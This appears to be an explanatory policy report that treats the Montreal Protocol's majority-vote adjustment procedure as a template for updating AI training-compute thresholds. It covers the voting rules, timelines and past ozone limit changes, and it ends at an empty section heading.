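# Montreal Protocol adjustments as a template for revising AI compute thresholds by majority vote

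## The ozone treaty, compute thresholds and the problem of outdated numbers

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals each member state may make and use. Under Article 2(9), once a chemical is on the treaty's lists, member states can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote. The new limits bind every member state, including those that voted no, without ratification. This is unusual, since most treaties bind a state to a new obligation only if that state accepts it.

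Designers of international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Most of the proposals reviewed in Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. That means writing a number into a treaty, and the right number changes as the technology does. A vote like the Montreal Protocol's is one way to keep the number current. No AI treaty that allows such votes is in force, so the approach is untested for AI.

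### The Convention and the Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced in 1928 to replace more hazardous household refrigerants, and by the middle of the century they were in air conditioners, plastics and hairspray. In the early 1970s scientists began to suspect that CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which filters out the ultraviolet-B radiation that causes skin cancers and cataracts. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) traces what governments did next. They could not agree on specific controls, so in March 1985 they adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, which obliged states to cooperate on future measures but required no cuts. That year scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits.

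The Montreal Protocol's first limits covered CFCs and the fire-fighting chemicals called halons. Ten articles now set limits on chemicals ranging from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons, which are climate-warming coolants added by the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Under the treaty, a listed chemical is a "controlled substance" and a dated limit on it is a "control measure."

The limits apply to production and consumption. Production is what a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what its factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so a country that imports its entire supply still has a limit. Both are weighted by each chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which measures the harm a kilogram does to ozone relative to the common coolant CFC-11, whose ODP is 1. A party multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by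 its ODP and adds up the results for the group, and the limit applies to that total. For example, a country that consumes 100 tonnes of halon-1211 (ODP 3) and 10 tonnes of halon-1301 (ODP 10) has a halon consumption of 100 × 3 + 10 × 10 = 400 ODP-weighted tonnes.

The current text first limits developed countries' CFC consumption to its 1986 level, then to a quarter of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. Under Article 5, developing countries with low past consumption ("Article 5 parties") get later deadlines and financial help, but their targets are also binding. The money comes from a Multilateral Fund, which had received $5 billion in contributions by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center. Both groups take part in the annual Meeting of the Parties, which adopts changes to the treaty.

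### Adjustments and amendments

Parties can change the Protocol by adjustment or by amendment, and its value as a model for AI depends largely on the difference. An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical that the treaty already controls, or a conversion factor such as the chemical's ODP. The Meeting of the Parties adopts adjustments by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote that must include a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party without ratification. An amendment changes the treaty itself, for instance by adding a chemical, and binds only the states that ratify it.

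The parties sometimes adjust and amend the protocol at the same meeting. At their ninth meeting, in Montreal in September 1997, they adopted three decisions on adjustments and an amendment. The UN Secretary-General, who as the treaty's depositary keeps the text and notifies parties of changes, announced them all in a single notice, *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment by the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997). The adjustments took effect on 5 June 1998. The amendment needed twenty ratifications to take effect, and even then it bound only the states that had ratified it.

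### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled; the car's speed would correspond to the number of operations a chip performs per second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, and 10^26 in a little under four months.

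A developer can also estimate the figure from the model's size and the amount of training data. For an ordinary language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe both this method and counting from the hardware. They suggest that an inspector compare the two results to check what a developer declares.

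A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law regulates or forbids a model. A major advantage is that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, while the model's abilities show only afterwards. Researchers connect the two through scaling laws, which describe how the errors in a model's predictions fall along a fairly smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A company that rents out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets.

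Training compute is less closely linked to danger than to error rates. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the smooth curve relating compute to error rates. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination, and recommends that every threshold come with a mechanism for updating it.

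Two compute thresholds are law at the end of 2026. One is the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

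The other number, 10^26, is used in American state laws. It first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set the first compute threshold anywhere and which President Trump revoked on returning to office. California then wrote 10^26 into a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York adopted nearly the same definition in March 2026 and dropped two other tests from its original law, one for models that cost more than $100 million in compute and one for models distilled from larger ones. Illinois adopted the same figure on 6 July and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

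Of the three state laws, only California's is in effect in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the Illinois law's duties begin only in 2028. The state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. There was still no federal counterpart in October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveyed the three states.

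The laws set different thresholds and also differ in what compute they count. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. The EU counts all the compute used to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. California and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross their 10^26 threshold after its main training is over.

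### How a fixed number goes out of date

A kilogram of CFC-11 does the same damage to ozone now as it did in 1987. The limits on it needed revision because people learned more about the damage and found substitutes. With compute, the value of the unit that the law counts changes from year to year, in two opposing ways.

Better training methods make a fixed threshold too lax. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. Suppose it has grown by a factor E since lawmakers set a threshold T. A developer who stays just under T can now build a model that once would have required E × T. If E is 10 and T is 10^25 FLOP, models as capable as those that used to need 10^26 FLOP now fall below the threshold. How fast E grows is disputed, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements had the same effect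 as doubling the compute budget every nine months.

Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect. It doesn't change what a model trained at T can do, but it lowers the price of training one, and that price kept small developers outside the law's scope. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, as chips got cheaper and spending rose. Many companies can reach a threshold three years after only the leading ones could reach it in 2023, some of them with models that are unremarkable by then and that experience has shown to be fairly harmless. This seems to have happened with the European threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months.

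Whether the threshold should go down or up depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as algorithms improve. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models of the day, it has to rise as those models use more compute. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim, because it gets harder over time to determine how much compute corresponds to a given level of capability. They would set the threshold to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. That is a sensible use of a regulator's limited staff, but it stops covering models that are still dangerous after they have become cheap to train. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so when fifty stronger models exist.

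A third kind of ageing affects how compute is counted. Erben and colleagues point out that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a count of training operations leaves out that compute. Developers also train models on text generated by other models, which raises the question of which model's total should include the compute used to generate it. Raising or lowering T fixes neither problem, so the rules for counting have to change as well.

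The EU is a first test of whether the power to revise a compute threshold is enough, and so far that power has gone unused. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this without a new treaty or act of parliament. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Legislators also amended the AI Act in 2026, and the July text keeps the threshold at 10^25. Some of the delay may be deliberate, since companies want to know which rules will apply to them next year.

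### From ozone to AI

The ozone treaty is a popular model for other fields because it worked. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover by mid-century. The Stimson Center, a policy research institute, drew lessons from the treaty for cybersecurity, not AI. It credits the result to a mixture of rewards and penalties: the fund for developing countries, limits on trade with states outside the treaty, and yearly reporting of data. It also emphasizes the role of the expert panels, whose members set out options and did not speak for governments. According to one source it cites, only 15 manufacturers made the chemicals at the outset, which must have made the process much easier. These lessons are mainly about getting states to join and comply, and less about how to change a limit once they have joined.

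The legal form of the Vienna Convention has a clear counterpart in writing on AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention on global AI challenges, and a study by Villalobos and Maas of the prospects for such a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues also find that the need to revise compute thresholds is a common theme. A draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil would have its parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, an arrangement similar to the Montreal Protocol's Meeting of the Parties.

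No such rule exists in international law. The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no compute threshold. It had 21 signatories in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that it needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members. Ratification is slow even for willing parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and ratified on 15 May 2026. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it would have grown between four and five times in those twenty months.

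In the autumn of 2026, governments were still arguing about whether to have a global agreement at all. Finland and Norway led 20 other countries, with the EU's backing, in calling for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU was pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations but had so far failed to win over President Trump.

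## How an adjustment is made, step by step

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol has four subparagraphs, which cover what the parties may change, how much notice they get of a proposal, how they decide, and when the decision takes effect. The current wording is in a consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which includes changes up to 2018. Most of the procedure dates from 1987, but the parties replaced the voting rule in 1990.

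### The evidence and the permitted changes

Every adjustment must be based on an assessment under Article 6, which requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The parties convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. The parties can act before a full cycle has passed, as they did when they adjusted limits in 1995 and again in 1997. They also don't have to follow the panels' recommendations. Article 2(9) leaves the decision to them and assigns no one to check that a change fits the evidence.

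On this basis the parties may adjust:

- the ozone-depleting potentials in the annexes, which are the lists of controlled substances;
- the global warming potentials in the annexes, which compare the warming from a kilogram of a gas over 100 years with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide;
- the limits on production and consumption, including their scope, amount and timing.

Changing an ozone-depleting potential can have a large effect or almost none. In 1995 the parties accepted Kenya's proposal to lower the potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. The scientific panel had put the true value between 0.3 and 0.9. Methyl bromide has its own limit, set as a percentage of what a country used in 1991. If the new factor applies to both past and present use, both fall by the same proportion, so the permitted tonnage stays the same.

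When one limit covers several chemicals, raising one chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) can put a country over the limit even if its use of every chemical stays the same. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes each of two chemicals in the baseline year, one with an ODP of 1 and the other with an ODP of 0.6. Its baseline is 160 ODP-weighted tonnes, and a 50% limit allows 80. It now uses 130 tonnes of the weaker chemical and none of the stronger, or 78 weighted tonnes, so it complies. If the parties raise the weaker chemical's ODP to 0.8, the baseline rises to 180 and the limit to 90, but the country's consumption rises to 104, so it no longer complies.

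The 1987 text did not mention global warming potentials. The current annexes still list some gases without one, and these gases count as zero until the parties add a value by adjustment. A vote can therefore make a gas count in the climate calculation for the first time.

Article 2(9) allows "adjustments and reductions" to the limits, which on its face covers loosening as well as tightening. At the 1995 meeting in Vienna, several delegates objected to suggestions for weakening the 2010 phase-out of CFCs in developing countries, which the parties had agreed only five years earlier. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the treaty's secretariat, recorded the objections in its *Report of the Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995).

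### Six months' notice

The secretariat has to send proposed adjustments to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider them. For the June 1990 meeting, UNEP told the parties to submit their proposals by 1 December 1989. The six-month rule gives governments time to consult their industries and ministries, and stops a majority from introducing a new limit on the last day of a conference.

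The proposed text doesn't fix the final numbers. In May 1995, a group of lawyers compiled the proposals for that December's Vienna meeting in UNEP's *The Report of the Legal Drafting Group on Possible Adjustments and Amendment* (1995). They put square brackets around dates and percentages that governments still had to consider. One disputed percentage helped set the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone than CFCs and had become a common replacement for them. A developed country's cap was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption. The bracketed proposals would have lowered the 3.1% to 1.5% or 2.6%, and the parties settled on 2.8%. For a country that had consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989, the change lowered the cap by 30 tonnes.

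The same thing happened with methyl bromide. The May document proposed ending its use in developed countries, with exemptions, in either 2001 or 2011, and the parties chose 2010. Governments knew from the notice which limits were open to change and roughly how far they might move, but they settled the final figures by bargaining.

### Consensus first

The parties must make "every effort" to agree by consensus and may vote only as a last resort. They reached consensus in 1995, but UNEP's *Report of the Preparatory Meeting for the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) shows that they were still divided a week before the decision. Many governments wanted to lower the HCFC percentage to 2 and bring the phase-out forward from 2030 to 2015, while many others wanted to leave the schedule alone. Many also opposed any control on methyl bromide in developing countries, where farmers depended on it.

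By the end of that preparatory session, the negotiators had narrowed most questions to two options. On HCFCs, the options were 2.1% with a phase-out in 2015 and the existing 3.1% with a phase-out in 2030. A contact group under John Whitelaw of Australia took over the control measures, and a smaller group of "friends of the President" was to settle whatever remained. The parties adopted the adjustments without a vote at the closing session on 7 December.

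Some governments attached conditions to their agreement. South Africa accepted 2.8% provided that the rest of the HCFC schedule stayed unchanged until after 2005, so that industry would know the rules for ten years. It asked for the decision to include this promise. The adopted text does not include it, so South Africa's condition is on record only as a comment.

These meetings can adopt a decision by consensus even when one party objects. In Vienna, Russia objected to a decision about its own non-compliance that included restrictions on its exports. It asked for a vote and announced that it would vote against the disputed paragraphs. The secretariat explained that when a single party objects, the practice is to adopt the decision by consensus and record the objection in the report. According to UNEP, the meeting did so. That decision was about compliance, and treating a major producer's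 objection to a new limit in the same way would take more political courage. But if the practice also applies to adjustments, a single state can neither block a change nor force a vote on it.

### The voting rule of 1987

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (British government printing, 1990) originally required two-thirds of the parties present and voting to support an adjustment. Those in favour also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances.

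Any group with more than a third of the votes could therefore block a change, and so could any group with more than half of the consumption, however few its members. If one country accounted for 30% of consumption and another for 21%, those two could stop an adjustment that every other party supported. They could do this without attending the vote, because the total included the consumption of all parties, present or not.

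The consumption test favoured industrialized countries because a developing country qualified for special treatment under Article 5 only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Countries that met this condition were numerous enough to block an adjustment, but they were unlikely to reach the half of total consumption that the test required.

The 1987 text also made one scheduled cut especially hard to cancel. Developed countries were to reduce CFC consumption to half its 1986 level from July 1998 unless the parties decided otherwise, which required the support of parties with two-thirds of consumption. Adopting a new cut required the support of parties with only half of consumption. A UNEP draft of the treaty had also set the threshold for cancelling the cut at half, so the negotiators knowingly raised it.

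### The voting rule since 1990

At their second meeting, in London in June 1990, the parties replaced the consumption test with a double majority. Under the new rule, set out in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), an adjustment still needs two-thirds of the votes, but it also needs a majority among the Article 5 parties (developing countries) and a majority among the other parties. The same amendment set up the Multilateral Fund and applied the same voting rule to decisions about it. Developing countries thus gained a collective veto over both adjustments and Fund decisions.

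The parties could change the voting rule only by amendment, not by adjustment. The amendment needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1 January 1992. The parties made their first adjustments at the London meeting that adopted the amendment, while the old rule was still in force.

The Protocol has 198 parties, according to a UNEP note on elections at its meetings. If all of them vote, an adjustment needs a two-thirds majority of 132, so 67 votes against it are enough to block it. It also needs a majority within each group, so half of a group's votes are enough to block it.

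The size of each group matters here. UNEP's *Classification of Parties* is the official list, and parties occasionally move from one group to the other. At the Vienna meeting, for example, a committee recommended moving Kuwait into the Article 5 group, and it had proposed removing Mauritania until that country reported its data. The present split is close to 148 Article 5 parties and 50 others. The table compares this with early 1990, when the British printing listed 50 parties, about 20 of them developing countries. The last row assumes that only two-thirds of the parties attend, the minimum for taking decisions, and that all 50 developed countries are among them.

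| Parties voting | Votes needed in favour | Votes against that block overall | Votes against that block among Article 5 parties | Votes against that block among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (20 Article 5, 30 others) | 34 | 17 | 10 | 15 |
| 198 (148 Article 5, 50 others) | 132 | 67 | 74 | 25 |
| 132 (82 Article 5, 50 others) | 88 | 45 | 41 | 25 |

In early 1990 the new rule would have helped developing countries, because ten of them could have blocked a change, while an overall block took seventeen parties. At a full meeting today, their separate majority gives them no extra blocking power, because denying it takes 74 Article 5 votes and 67 votes from any parties are enough to defeat a proposal. The rule now helps developed countries, 25 of which can block an adjustment that the other 173 parties support. The 27 EU member states, none of which is an Article 5 party, could do this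 alone.

A group's separate majority makes blocking easier only while the group is less than twice the size of the other, because half of a group of size *a* is less than a third of *a* + *b* only when *a* is less than 2*b*. With 50 developed countries voting, the Article 5 majority therefore matters again once fewer than 100 Article 5 parties vote. That can happen because the rule counts only parties "present and voting", which usually excludes parties that abstain as well as those that don't attend. The Vienna meeting recognized the representatives of 111 parties, some of them provisionally. If all 111 had voted, 74 votes would have carried an adjustment and 38 would have blocked it overall.

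At the minimum attendance, 88 votes, or 44% of the membership, could bind all 198 parties if they included a majority of each group. Abstentions could lower that number further.

The EU is a party alongside its member states. If it doesn't cast a vote in addition to theirs, a full meeting has 197 votes. An adjustment then still needs 132 votes in favour, but 66 against are enough to stop it. The number of developed countries needed to block it stays at 25.

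### From decision to binding limit

After the parties decide, the depositary (the UN Secretary-General) must notify them "forthwith". The decision enters into force six months after the date of that notice unless the parties set another date. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) gives the dates for the Vienna decisions, which complete the timeline below.

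| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 May 1995 | Date of the document that compiles the proposals |
| 28 November to 1 December 1995 | Preparatory meeting narrows the options |
| 7 December 1995 | Parties adopt the adjustments by consensus |
| 5 February 1996 | Secretary-General notifies the parties |
| 5 August 1996 | Adjustments enter into force, except the new ODP for methyl bromide |
| 1 January 1997 | New ODP for methyl bromide enters into force |

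The process took just under fifteen months from the compiled proposals to the main date of entry into force, and eight of those months came after the parties had agreed. The depositary took sixty days to send the notice it was required to send "forthwith", and because the six months run from that notice, any delay in sending it postpones the new limits. The 1990 adjustments took slightly longer to enter into force after the parties agreed. They were adopted on 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

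The parties used their power to depart from the six-month default when they set a separate date for methyl bromide. The limits on methyl bromide run by calendar year, so starting the new ozone-depleting potential (ODP) on 1 January 1997 avoided changing the weighting partway through a year's accounts.

The date an adjustment enters into force also differs from the date companies have to cut their output. The Vienna adjustments became binding on states in August 1996, but developed countries did not have to make the first cut in methyl bromide, to 75% of the 1991 level, until 1 January 2001. Governments had six months from the notice to prepare for the legal change, and farmers and manufacturers had more than four years to prepare for the cut.

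An adjustment binds parties that abstained or missed the meeting as much as those that voted. But if an amendment added a chemical to the Protocol, adjustments to that chemical's limits bind only states that accepted the amendment. Under Article 17, a state that joins later must immediately meet the obligations that apply to the original members, including those from earlier decisions, subject to the special terms for developing countries.

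### What an outvoted party can do

Many treaties let a state join with a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept a particular provision. Article 18 of the Protocol forbids reservations, so a state cannot join on the condition that later adjustments won't apply to it.

A party that loses the vote on an adjustment cannot opt out of it. Article 2(9) contains no opt-out, although the drafters included one elsewhere in the treaty. Article 4 provides for an annex of products, such as refrigerators, that contain controlled substances, and requires parties to ban imports of those products from states outside the Protocol unless they have objected to the annex.

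An outvoted party has some ways to soften the result. It can propose another adjustment, or ask the parties to permit continued production for uses they agree are essential. At Vienna the parties allowed for "critical agricultural uses" of methyl bromide after the phase-out, which helped address South Africa's complaint that it had no proven replacement for all its crops. A developing country can also notify the secretariat that it cannot meet a limit because it has not received enough money or technology. The parties must consider the matter at their next meeting, and until then they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it. A party that wanted a stricter limit has an easier remedy, since Article 2(11) allows any party to adopt one on its own.

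A party's last option is to leave the Protocol. Under Article 19, a party may give notice of withdrawal once four years have passed since it took on the first CFC limit, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives the notice. For an original developed-country member, that limit began on 1 July 1989, so it could give notice from 1 July 1993 and leave a year later at the earliest. The 1987 text applied the four-year rule only to developing countries and left the others to the withdrawal terms of the Vienna Convention. The London Amendment extended the rule to all parties.

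The one-year wait to withdraw is longer than the six months an adjustment needs to enter into force. If a party that was free to leave had given notice on the day of the Vienna decision, 7 December 1995, it would have remained a member until 7 December 1996, and the main adjustments would have bound it for the last four months. If it had waited for the depositary's notice in February, they would have bound it for six months.

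That is a modest burden, and a departing state could avoid many of the new cuts because they began years later. A party that left in December 1996, for example, would have avoided the methyl bromide reduction of 2001. Trade restrictions are the larger burden. The London Amendment requires parties to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from states outside the Protocol and, from 1993, exports to them. A country that left in order to keep using these chemicals would have to make its own supply or find another outsider to sell to it. The parties may exempt a non-member from the trade bans, but only if they find that it fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to prove it.

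## What adjustments have changed since 1990

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven of their meetings. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, the official list from the Ozone Secretariat (the UNEP office that serves the treaty), contains fourteen texts because the parties often adopt a separate text for each annex of chemicals. Most of the texts bring deadlines forward, but some change a conversion factor, a baseline or an exemption.

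| Meeting | Texts | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 1 | Zero CFCs and halons in developed countries by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 2 | Zero halons by 1994; zero CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | 3 | Lower HCFC cap; lower ODP and a 2010 phase-out for methyl bromide; first HCFC dates for developing countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | 3 | Methyl bromide phase-out moved to 2005, and set at 2015 for developing countries; new production baselines for developing countries |
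| Beijing, 1999 | 3 | End dates for the extra production that developed countries could sell to developing countries |
| Montreal, 2007 | 1 | Faster HCFC phase-out for both groups |
| Quito, 2018 | 1 | More permitted uses of HCFCs after the phase-out |

The first five of the seven meetings took place within ten years. Eight years then passed before the next adjustment, and eleven more before the one in Quito, the latest on the list. Adjustments probably slowed mainly because the parties ran out of limits to tighten. Once a chemical's limit is zero, only the exemptions are left to tighten. The parties still have plenty of room to tighten the limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which they added in 2016. The HFC cuts run until 2047 (Birmpili, 2018, *Montreal Protocol at 30*), and the parties have not yet adjusted them.

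### CFCs: from a 50% cut to a phase-out

The 1987 treaty required developed countries to hold CFC consumption at its 1986 level, cut it by 20% from July 1993 and halve it from July 1998. New measurements soon made this look inadequate. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) describes a 1988 review by NASA and other agencies. After allowing for natural variation, the reviewers found small but statistically significant changes in the ozone layer between 1979 and 1986, and they thought CFCs might well be the cause. The losses over Antarctica were much larger. Between August and early October 1987, the ozone there thinned from the equivalent of a 3.0 mm layer at sea level to 1.3 mm. Common CFCs last 75 to 110 years in the atmosphere, so halving emissions would only have slowed their build-up.

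In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC consumption. *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) limited consumption to 50% of the 1986 level from 1995, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000. The parties also committed to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At that review, in Copenhagen, they lowered the limit to 25% from 1994 and zero from 1996.

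The table shows how much each schedule allowed a developed country to consume, as a percentage of its 1986 level. The 1987 limits ran from July to June, so the 1998 figure is an average.

| Year | 1987 treaty | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
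| Each year from 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, 1994 to 2005 | 735 | 245 | 50 |

Two adjustments cut the total permitted over those twelve years from more than seven years' worth of 1986 consumption to half a year's worth, and no country had to ratify the change. These figures are legal limits rather than estimates of actual consumption, and some companies might have abandoned CFCs early anyway.

The London schedule was briefly looser than the original treaty. It dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993, so countries could have stayed at their 1986 level until the end of 1994. In exchange, the 50% cut came three and a half years earlier. The London text also set a limit of 150% of the 1986 level for July 1991 to December 1992. This did not loosen the yearly limit, because the period lasted eighteen months. The longer period moved the start of the treaty's accounting year from July to January.

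Developed countries could still make some CFCs after their own limit reached zero, because developing countries needed them during their longer transition. The London text allowed each developed country to produce up to 15% of its 1986 output for this purpose, with no end date. The parties set one in Beijing in 1999. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* and the two later sets reproduced with them, a developed country's production for developing countries had to fall to 80% of its 1995–1997 average from 2003, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007 and zero from 2010. The parties could make this change by adjustment because the allowance was part of the limit on a chemical already in the treaty.

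### Methyl bromide and the HCFC cap

Two of the changes made in Vienna in 1995 each replaced a single number. One lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, which had little effect on how much of it countries could use.

The other change lowered the percentage in the HCFC cap formula from 3.1% to 2.8%. This carried through to every later stage of the phase-out, because each stage's limit is a percentage of the cap. For a developed country that consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 300 of HCFCs in 1989, the cap fell from 610 to 580 tonnes, and the limit then planned for 2010, 35% of the cap, fell from 213.5 to 203 tonnes, a reduction of about 5% in each case.

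Adjustments have changed the methyl bromide schedule more than the conversion factor. Until 1995, developed countries only had to keep consumption at or below its 1991 level. The Vienna adjustment that year added cuts to 75% of that level from 2001, 50% from 2005 and zero from 2010. Two years later, in Montreal, the parties replaced these with cuts to 75% from 1999, 50% from 2001, 30% from 2003 and zero from 2005. This lowered the total a country could consume from 1999 to 2009 from 7.5 times its 1991 amount to 3.1 times, a reduction of almost 60%.

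In 1995, developing countries agreed only to freeze their use of methyl bromide from 2002 at its 1995–1998 average. In 1997 they accepted a 20% cut from 2005 and a phase-out in 2015, although many of their governments had opposed any control at all two years earlier.

The Montreal text also widened an exemption. In 1995 the parties had reserved the right to permit "critical agricultural uses" after the phase-out. In 1997 they dropped the word "agricultural" at the same meeting where they brought the end date forward by five years. Methyl bromide used for quarantine, or for treating goods before shipment, did not count towards the limits under either text.

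### The faster HCFC phase-out of 2007

By 2007, HCFCs had replaced CFCs in much of the world's cooling equipment. The parties had always treated them as a temporary substitute, but developing countries could use them without limit until 2016 and did not have to stop until 2040. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000) lists the schedule of cuts that developed countries already had. At their nineteenth meeting, in Montreal in September 2007, the parties rewrote both timetables in *Decision XIX/6*.

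| Limit on HCFC consumption | Before 2007 | After 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developed countries (share of cap)** | | |
| From 2010 | 35% | 25% |
| From 2015 | 10% | 10% |
| From 2020 | 0.5%, for servicing existing equipment | Zero, except 0.5% for servicing existing equipment |
| From 2030 | Zero | Zero |
| **Developing countries (share of baseline)** | | |
| Baseline | Consumption in 2015 | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
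| Freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| From 2015 | No cut | 90% |
| From 2020 | No cut | 65% |
| From 2025 | No cut | 32.5% |
| From 2030 | No cut | Zero, except an average of 2.5% for servicing existing equipment |
| From 2040 | Zero | Zero |

The adjustment changed developed countries' consumption limits only modestly, lowering just the limit for 2010 to 2014. It changed their production limits more. The treaty had previously frozen production without phasing it out, but production now had to follow the same steps as consumption.

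The change was much larger for developing countries. If a country's consumption had stayed level from 2009 until the old phase-out date, the old rules would have allowed it to consume 27 times its yearly baseline between 2013 and 2039. The new rules allow about 11.6 times the baseline, or 43% as much. The difference was greater still for a country with growing demand for air conditioning, because the old limit would have risen with its consumption until 2015.

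The old baseline created a perverse incentive to consume more, because each extra tonne a country consumed in 2015 would have raised its allowance for the next 24 years. Moving the baseline to 2009 and 2010 shortened the time in which a country could gain by consuming more, but it did not remove the incentive, as both years were still in the future when the parties met.

In return, the parties agreed in the same decision that the Multilateral Fund would be "stable and sufficient" to meet developing countries' agreed extra costs of the faster schedule. They also told the Fund's managers to change the eligibility rules for factories built after 1995 and for "second conversions" of factories that had already switched from CFCs to HCFCs and would now have to switch again. The new limits are in the adjusted treaty text, while the funding promise is in the accompanying decision. A country that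 accepted the limits was therefore relying on later funding rounds to deliver the money.

DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, had earlier described adjustments as "non-negotiated" changes that bind every party. Adjustments do avoid the need to negotiate and ratify a new treaty, but the parties bargained over dates and money to reach the 2007 adjustment, which they adopted by consensus.

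### Loosening a limit by adjustment

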